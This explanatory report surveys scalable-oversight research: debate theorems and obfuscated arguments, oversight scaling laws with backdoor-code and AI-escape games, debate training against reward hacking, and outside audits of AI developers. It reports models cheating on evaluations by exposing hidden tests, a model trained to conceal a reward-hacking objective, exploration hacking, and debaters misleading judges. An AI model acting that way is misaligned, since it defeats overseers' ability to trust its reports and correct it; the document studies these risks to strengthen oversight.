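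A single AI system that supplies answers and evidence can help a judge limited to polynomial time with questions in NP, the class where a correct "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. Debate covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and researchers generally believe it is much larger. One PSPACE problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

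Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The formula means that the debater arguing for "yes" has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the opponent replies (x₁), the first debater can answer with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge rules for "yes." With only the first statement and no opponent, the formula describes NP.

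The judge may also have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which one side writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. For s steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits: log₂(s) to find the disputed step, one for its result and two for its inputs. That is 13 bits for 1,024 steps and about 23 for a million.

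According to these results, a judge could have almost arbitrarily fewer resources than the debaters. But both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the false half of a range or the wrong step in a computation. Real systems have limited computing power, and finding a flaw can take far more of it than producing the flawed argument.

### An error that nobody can locate

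Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, and one of them is false. If the honest debater can always tell which half contains the flaw, ten halvings reduce the 1,024 steps to one. The judge checks only that step, finds it false, and rules correctly.

If the honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, it has to guess. Checking ten steps at random would have a 10 in 1,024 chance of finding the flaw, or just under 1%, and a 50% chance would take 512 checks.

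The honest debater can be in this position even when it is certain that the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They found it around 2020 while running debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and this seemed possible to them for every question they were studying.

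They also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks some statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, so there is always exactly one mistake. An opponent who knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true has only an even chance of picking the mistake. The debater can defend both claims in the same way, using new statements, which gives four claims and still only one mistake. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and one mistake, as in the example above.

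The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain an error. An honest argument can also have 1,024 steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong without saying which. If the judge checks a few steps, those steps will almost certainly be correct whether or not the argument contains an error. Innocent defendants have a similar problem. They know that the state's case contains a mistake, but they may not know whether it is in the blood test or the eyewitness's memory.

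Barnes and Christiano concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if it were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also use random numbers.

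### Making the honest debater's work affordable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids hidden flaws by making one debater write out the whole argument. The parties first agree on a procedure for answering the question, such as a set of rules for reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater carries out the procedure and records every step. Its opponent goes through the record and either accepts it or points to a step it says is wrong. A human judge checks only that step. In the 1,024-step example, an honest opponent would check every step by predicting what a human would say about it, and the judge would check one.

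The basic theorem applies to a procedure that takes T steps and assumes that the same question always gets the same human answer. It also requires cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. Under these conditions, an honest debater needs computing time on the order of T log T and wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows.

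This is the clearest case of a procedure making up for a resource gap. The agreed procedure limits the length of the argument, so a debater with more resources can't pad it, and an honest opponent can recognize any false step by checking it. The honest debater can have far fewer resources than a dishonest one, but it still needs enough to go through the entire argument once.

The requirement to write everything out is hard to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument a human could check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the version another AI system could check is short. Similarly, an experienced engineer may see at a glance that a design will fail but need a long report to prove it to someone without training.

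Human judgments also vary, so a second theorem assigns each question a probability that the human answers "yes". It limits how sensitive the final answer can be to these probabilities. If each shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K times δ. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so there is a real saving only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 32 for a 1,024-step argument. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

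A constant number of judgments can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would take millions of human judgments even if K were 1. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments scales with the length of the argument, not that the number would be small in practice. It also doesn't show what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions.

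### Debating without knowing where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a different procedure, which doesn't require anyone to write out the whole argument or locate the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it thinks is too high or too low and breaks that part down further. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges whether the last estimate was right. The prover gets a larger reward the further off an estimate was, but only if it correctly predicted whether the estimate was too high or too low.

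Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover a good average reward against any estimator, however powerful, provided that the prover can answer every part correctly and its argument is stable. It also guarantees that for each dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low while using not much more computing power than the prover.

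An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ times ε whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the claim would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, enough to bring support down to half, so ρ is 4. For the chain of 1,024 steps that must all be right, ρ is 1,024. An honest prover with only unstable arguments may lose, so the protocol can reject true claims. But its protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that proof-checking software could handle mathematical claims, whose proofs often depend on every step.

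This theorem helps a debater with limited computing power less than the theorem about doubly-efficient debate does. An honest estimator needs somewhat more computing power than its dishonest opponent, and the amount rises steeply with the number of parts in each split. With q parts, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The rules can therefore make up for the judge's lack of resources but not for the estimator's.

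The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over many questions, and the right estimator depends on the prover. The proof shows that such an estimator exists, but nobody could use the proof's method to build one, because it requires the true answers. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem, caused by the original definition of stability, and the version dated July 2026 fixes it.

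Those three and Brown-Cohen have since devised a simpler protocol with stronger guarantees. In the version in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the challenger can win at once by showing that an argument is too fragile, for example because it relies on a majority of 50 studies out of 99. Otherwise the challenger picks a part of the argument at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each part matters, and the debate continues there. The challenger doesn't need to know which parts are false, so it can be much less capable than a dishonest opponent. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

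If the argument's answer is wrong, one debate exposes it with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. The table shows this bound for a claim that rests on 99 parts, two-thirds of them supposedly true, where each part rests on 99 more in the same way. Each debate ends with at most one human judgment.

| Rounds | Claims at the bottom of the full argument | Minimum chance that one debate exposes the error | Debates that guarantee a 99% chance |
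|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 293 |

With three rounds, 293 human judgments work nearly as well as checking almost a million claims. Fragile arguments don't allow this reduction. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it relies only on human judgments, without access to the process that produces them. For 1,024 separate steps that must all be right, their bound implies that the challenger and the judge together need at least 820 checks to be right 90% of the time. Doubly-efficient debate is also subject to this limit, because the honest debater does the checking that the judge avoids.

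An overseer without a strong AI system of its own could therefore gain a lot by insisting on robust arguments. A safety case with several independent lines of evidence might qualify, but one that fails if any of a thousand assumptions is false would not. The overseer would still have to know how the conclusion depends on the evidence, and a developer could misrepresent that relationship too.

### From theorems to trained models

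These theorems show that good strategies exist, but AI systems may not learn them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the most detailed account of what else would have to be true. It outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI research agent inside the company won't sabotage its work, for instance by faking results.

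The developer would first have to show that training had taught the agent to debate well. Training could get stuck on a mediocre strategy, or the agent could engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The debate would then not show which side had the better case. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect exploration hacking but say they don't know how to rule it out.

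The developer would also have to show that good debaters give correct answers. Random mistakes by human judges should average out over many debates, but biases that judges share won't. A prover might use the same word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so that each part looks right on its own. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. Some knowledge, such as a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, comes from seeing many examples and may be impossible to defend step by step.

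Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several accurate statements that would all win, and can use that choice to influence what the judge believes about something else. In their model of doubly-efficient debate, the amount of extra information a debater conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round contains very little. They propose having the opponent look for a consistent slant across several rounds, which limits the problem but gives the judge more work.

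After training, the agent could start to behave differently in real use. Buhl and colleagues would keep training it through debate while it works, and allow it to work only where a few mistakes can't do much harm. Their agent runs in a data center with no outside connection, and the developer resets everything perhaps every 12 hours. Debaters check the final research paper repeatedly, and the developer uses it only if it passes every time.

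Buhl and colleagues judged that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques," though they thought further research could make it much stronger. The theorem about prover-estimator debate, unpublished when they wrote, fills one of the gaps for stable arguments, but it doesn't help with exploration hacking or biased judges. The sketch also doesn't apply where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because the developer couldn't correct the agent afterward.

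## How oversight accuracy changes as the capability gap widens

Even if a theorem shows that a weak judge could rule correctly on much stronger debaters' arguments, it takes experiments to find out how often a real judge does. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's success rate falls as the system it oversees becomes more capable. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight.

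### Separate ratings for each role

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Engels and colleagues gave each model two such ratings per game, one for its results as the overseer and one for its results as the system being overseen, because a model that is good at catching deception may be bad at deceiving. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is its opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

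p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50% chance of success. At 200 points behind, its chance is 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%. This falls to 1/11, or about 9%, at 400 points and about 1% at 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game. As a measure of general ability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. They expected general ability to affect game ratings in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't really play the game, so a little more ability makes no difference. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its game rating rises in a straight line:

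E(g) = E(g₁) + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. The slope α is how many points of game skill a model gains per point of general ability. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the models' ratings followed this pattern, apart from some scatter among the weaker models.

The same gap in general ability can therefore have different effects in different games. Suppose an overseer is 400 general points weaker than its opponent. If the game favors neither side and the opponent gains one point of game skill per general point, the overseer has the 9% chance of winning calculated above. If the rules instead give the overseer a 300-point advantage when both sides are equally able, it is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. If the opponent's extra general ability also doesn't improve its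 game skill, the overseer keeps the full 300-point advantage and wins 85% of the time.

The four games differed in these ways:

| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of six by discussion and voting | Overseer wins more | Opponent wins more, but gains less than overseers do |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters has the right answer | Overseer wins more | Little change |
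| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program contains a hidden flaw | Small gain for the overseer | Large gain for the opponent |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Overseer wins more | Little change |

In a quantitative version of the procedure view, Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent does.

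However, the slopes may partly measure something other than oversight. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to catch than those of less capable models. In Wargames, a third model decided who had won, and a model can describe an escape much more easily than it can carry one out.

The Debate result has a different problem. The same model argued both sides, so a more capable model made both the right and wrong answers more persuasive, which explains why the debaters' line is flat. The judges' line rose, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. The more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, their advantage would disappear on questions that no judge can answer alone, the ones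 people need debate for.

### Chains of overseers

Overseers can split a wide capability gap into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the system that people want to oversee. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

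Splitting the gap into smaller steps can lower or raise the chance that oversight succeeds, depending on how much the rules favor the overseer. In a game that favors neither side, where each point of general capability adds one point of game skill for both, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed only 6% of the time. Splitting can help when the rules give the overseer a 600-point head start at each step. If the gap is 800 points, a single step leaves the overseer 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of success. With four steps of 200 points, each overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, and all four win 68% of the time. Adding more steps eventually lowers the overall chance, which falls to 65% with eight.

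The researchers estimated the success rate for each of their games at a general gap of 400 points, using whatever number of steps worked best. It was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A random player almost never wins the other three games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer.

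Nobody ran these chains. The models' Arena scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so every estimate at 400 points comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. In the Backdoor Code games that were played, even the strongest models got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and Arena votes partly reflect people's taste in style. The estimates also treat the links as independent, although models that share a blind spot could all miss the same thing. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's systems. The more lasting result is that a chain helps only if each overseer has an advantage in its game.

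A chain must keep working over repeated use. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of getting through k uses without a failure is (1 − p)^k. At a 10% failure rate, that chance falls below one half by the seventh use, and at 1% by the sixty-ninth. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors that requires the frequency of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 per year.

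### Evenly matched debaters and weaker judges

Experiments from 2026 used newer models and studied debate more closely. Elasky and colleagues compared a judge who heard from both a proposer and a critic with one who heard only the proposer defend its answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Their score averages the judge's performance on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge who approved everything would do badly.

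| Debaters | Judge | Debater's solo success | Judge's solo success | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

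The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain these results. It was almost the same in the first and third rows, about 9 points, but the critic helped a lot in the first and hardly at all in the third. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the first row shrank to 7.3 points. As noted earlier, the critic's benefit depended on whether it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and whether the judge checked what it said. The gpt-oss judge checked less when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one.

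More argument did not help either. Leaving out the rebuttals changed few verdicts and made no measurable difference to the score. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer that defended its own answer did not work as well as having a critic. An overseer with limited resources would do best to get one independent critique and use the remaining resources to check it.

Carro and colleagues also found that it matters whether an adviser has an opponent. Their human judges became more accurate after a debate, as described earlier, but their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, even though they became more confident. After debates, by contrast, confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. Of the human judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence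 at 75 or more out of 100. People could act on the confident verdicts and check the rest more closely, although only 28% of verdicts would meet a threshold of 85.

Pooling several people's votes worked better than relying on one judge. When the researchers combined human verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy further. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, and a judge in the minority changed its answer more than half the time. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different assigned personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the improvement.

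### When the judge's verdicts train the debaters

In these experiments the debaters never learned from the verdicts. A developer who trained models through debate would reward them for winning, which would give them a chance to discover the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with math problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains one AI system using another's verdicts as the reward. A model wrote solutions, and a weaker judge decided whether each final answer was right. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

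Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its solutions had started to get worse, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic, with a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

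The two-point gain is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one, which matters more because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

The researchers then widened the gap by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. This judge became unreliable sooner. But when the solver could reply to the critic, the model's accuracy came close to what it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had brought no benefit with the stronger judge, which may be why Elasky and colleagues, whose judges had no such restrictions, saw no gain from rebuttals.

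Debate worked only once the researchers also capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which persuaded the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems at the start, so they limited its reasoning to make the task harder. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, but they don't know exactly why debate kept their judge reliable.

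### Overseers who already trust the system

An overseer usually knows the system's answer and has some idea of how often the system is right. Recchia and colleagues studied how this knowledge affects people's judgment, using two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

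In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have been higher if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a simple kind of debate. This made no clear difference overall, but it helped on the questions where the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

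The second study gave people far more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read the AI's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterward, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This still happened in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. The half of the participants who also received a list of AI-written questions to look into were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who never saw the AI's answer also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 freelancers who had seen it, but a group of ten is too small to show that people do better without the AI.

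The simple detection model in an earlier section assumed that every extra check has some chance of finding a flaw. These participants seem to have used many of their checks to find support for what they already believed. An overseer who does this can spend more money and time and become more confident without catching more errors.

### Why the results conflict

In Carro and colleagues' results, the benefit of debate did not shrink steadily as judges got weaker. The accuracy of the smallest AI judge, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debates, but the human judges, who presumably knew least compared with the debaters, improved. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best at intermediate gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models too weak to follow the arguments. The human judges' improvement is hard to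 reconcile with this explanation unless following an argument takes different abilities from answering the question. The researchers could not test the idea because they did not vary the gap while keeping everything else the same.

The judge's prior knowledge also matters. The leading AI judges already had 85% to 93% of the answers right before the debate, which left little to gain. Researchers created more room for improvement by instructing half of the AI judges to start from a mistaken belief, but the results still varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 52% to 51%. Judges may accept a fact they lack more readily than one that requires them to give up a belief.

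The kind of task probably explains more. A critic can name an input on which a program gives the wrong output, and the judge can work through that one case, just as it could multiply 83 by 97. AI judges gained most clearly in programming, logic and math. Carro and colleagues' statements about technologies gave judges less to check, because a judge without outside sources has to decide which debater's account is more believable.

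The debaters' instructions also differed. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with the proposer, so its objections were informative. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend a false statement, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that it objected.

### Debates between unequal opponents

Carro and colleagues used copies of one model as debaters, so their study does not test what happens when one debater is better than the other, as with advocates in a courtroom. Elasky and colleagues also appear to have used the same model as proposer and critic in each pairing.

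Kenton and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring how a capability gap affects oversight accuracy. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not improve along with the solver was no better than no critic. They also matched solvers against critics from slightly different points in training. Early in training, whichever role had trained longer tended to do better, but the matches recorded only who won and not whether the judge was right.

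In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 620 cases in which two different models disagreed on a hard multiple-choice question and exactly one was right. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. In each pair, one model was right in about 65% of the cases and the other in about 35%. Each model had to defend its own answer for five rounds before a much weaker judge.

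Judges who watched the models debate chose the right answer 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking between the two answers at random. When the models argued without responding to each other, the judges were right 57.0% of the time. This format beat debate in eight of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. A judge who ignored the arguments and always chose the stronger model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

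In Jiang and colleagues' own method, the two models cooperate instead of competing. They look for the source of their disagreement, and either may change its answer. This raised the judges' accuracy to 62.1%, although debate was about 3 points better with more capable judges. But the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted the result, so the 62.1% mostly reflects how often the models settled on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are trying to get it right, so the method would not work between a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, or between an auditor and a developer that wanted to hide something.

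Their results also combine the two cases that matter most in court, when the stronger model is correct and when the weaker one is. The 49.2% could mean that judges were right about half the time in both cases, or that they were right 60% of the time when the stronger model was correct and only 29% of the time when the weaker one was. If the second is true, an honest but weaker opponent would usually lose. When the researchers selected questions so that each model was right about half the time, debate averaged about 42%, so one model's better record does not explain the poor result. This test did not separate the two cases either.

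An experiment could isolate the effect of a capability gap between debaters by keeping the judge and the questions the same and varying only the debaters. Researchers would choose several models, from weak to strong, and pair each one with every other and with a copy of itself. Each pair would debate every question twice, swapping sides, so that both models argued for the correct answer equally often and neither was given the stronger case more often. The main result would be the judge's accuracy at each gap size when the weaker debater is right.

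The Elo formula shows why the average would not be enough. The table gives a judge's accuracy as the gap between the debaters grows, assuming that a debater gains 200 Elo points with that judge by being right.

| Gap between debaters | Weaker debater is right | Stronger debater is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 points | 50% | 91% | 70% |
| 400 points | 24% | 97% | 60% |
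| 600 points | 9% | 99% | 54% |

At a gap of 400 points, average accuracy still looks better than guessing, but a weaker debater arguing for the true answer loses three times out of four. The experiment would show how many points a debater gains by arguing for the true answer, and whether rules such as word limits or a burden of proof increase that gain.

The same design could separate the effects of resources from those of capability. In one version, two copies of the same model would debate, with one given less computing time to prepare. In another, two different models would debate, and the weaker one would get increasing amounts of time until each model won equally often when it was right. If no amount of time were enough, equal budgets would not make that contest fair. The experiment would need both human and AI judges, since Carro and colleagues found that the two can respond to the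 same debates in opposite ways.

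## What outside auditors of AI developers can check today

Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster the company was improving its models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, which METR did mostly to analyze the data.

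This adds up to a little over six months of work for one person. If a year of a METR researcher's time costs $500,000, which is probably an overestimate, the staff time cost about $265,000. Going by its stock-market filing, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure roughly every eight minutes in the first half of 2026.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is up to four times as much staff time. Governments can spend more. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2024 the U.S. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together, these starting budgets would have paid for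 less than three days of Anthropic's computing in 2026, though the current budgets may be quite different.

These comparisons make auditors look weaker than they are, because the company spends most of its money on training models and running them for customers, and an auditor does not have to do either. Brundage and colleagues point out that the British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. A small team's findings depend heavily on what the company lets it see.

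### What a rigorous audit would need

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company. Testing a released model cannot show how well the company protects its models from theft, or what happens when its staff use a model that nobody outside has seen. Auditors would therefore need to look inside the models, see how the company trains them and divides up its computing power, read the records of its safety decisions and interview its staff. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises, or have an AI system summarize it for them.

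Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the lowest as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems. That level matches the best work outside assessors were doing in January 2026. The leading companies should soon reach the second level, at which auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole organization. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

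The paper also criticizes how much control developers have over assessments that use non-public information. Developers negotiate a separate contract for each assessment, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Each conclusion would lapse automatically once its assumptions stopped being true, which can happen within days if the company changes the model or the software around it.

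In a June 2026 test, METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR could use the finished model and read its raw chains of thought, and it received written answers to questions about OpenAI's key safety claims. But it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary.

The model cheated on the test more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its intermediate submissions. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how many of these attempts METR caught and how it scored them. More staff might have helped, since someone has to go through the model's work to find the cheating.

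However thoroughly outsiders examine a finished model, they can't learn everything that happened while the company was building it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually get a model to test. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for a long time before releasing it, and the risk then depends partly on the company's own monitoring and controls.

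### Whether access matters more than size

The most direct evidence on access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues hid a problem in a model and asked others to find it. The problem was a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the mistakes of the reward model, the AI system that scores its answers during training.

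The researchers trained a model on documents they had written about made-up mistakes in reward models, such as a tendency to give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these mistakes. It went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it not to admit this aim.

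Four teams that did not know the objective then had three days to investigate. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, much as a customer could. Only the three teams with fuller access found the hidden objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, provoked revealing behavior from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only try to provoke revealing behavior.

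One failure is weak evidence that access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. The teams may also have differed in skill. Searching the training data was probably easier than it would be in a real audit, because the researchers had planted documents there that described the mistakes the model was exploiting. The training data would not contain such an explanation if a model had picked up a bad objective by accident. All four teams examined a model with something wrong with it, so the experiment did not measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

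Marks and colleagues did not test whether a larger team could have made up for poor access. With ten times as many people, the fourth team could have tried many more conversations, one of which might have revealed the objective, but it still could not have searched the training data. In the simple detection model from earlier, extra checks do not help if all the flaws are in places the auditor is not allowed to look.

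A small team with deep access can probably find problems that a large team without it would miss. This advantage is limited because someone who understands each new set of files has to read it. Maurice Chiodo's remark about auditors with a million documents also applies to METR's two and a half people.

### A review of Anthropic's safety claims

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is an example of what access can add to an outside review. It assessed Anthropic's August report on the danger that the company's models could automate research. METR read a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. The redaction terms were the same as for METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

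METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a partial endorsement, whereas METR had found that Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion in the February report.

The private version of Anthropic's August report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that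 "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two."

The public statement was accurate, so a team of any size would have had trouble finding fault with it from the public report alone. METR needed the non-public version to do that.

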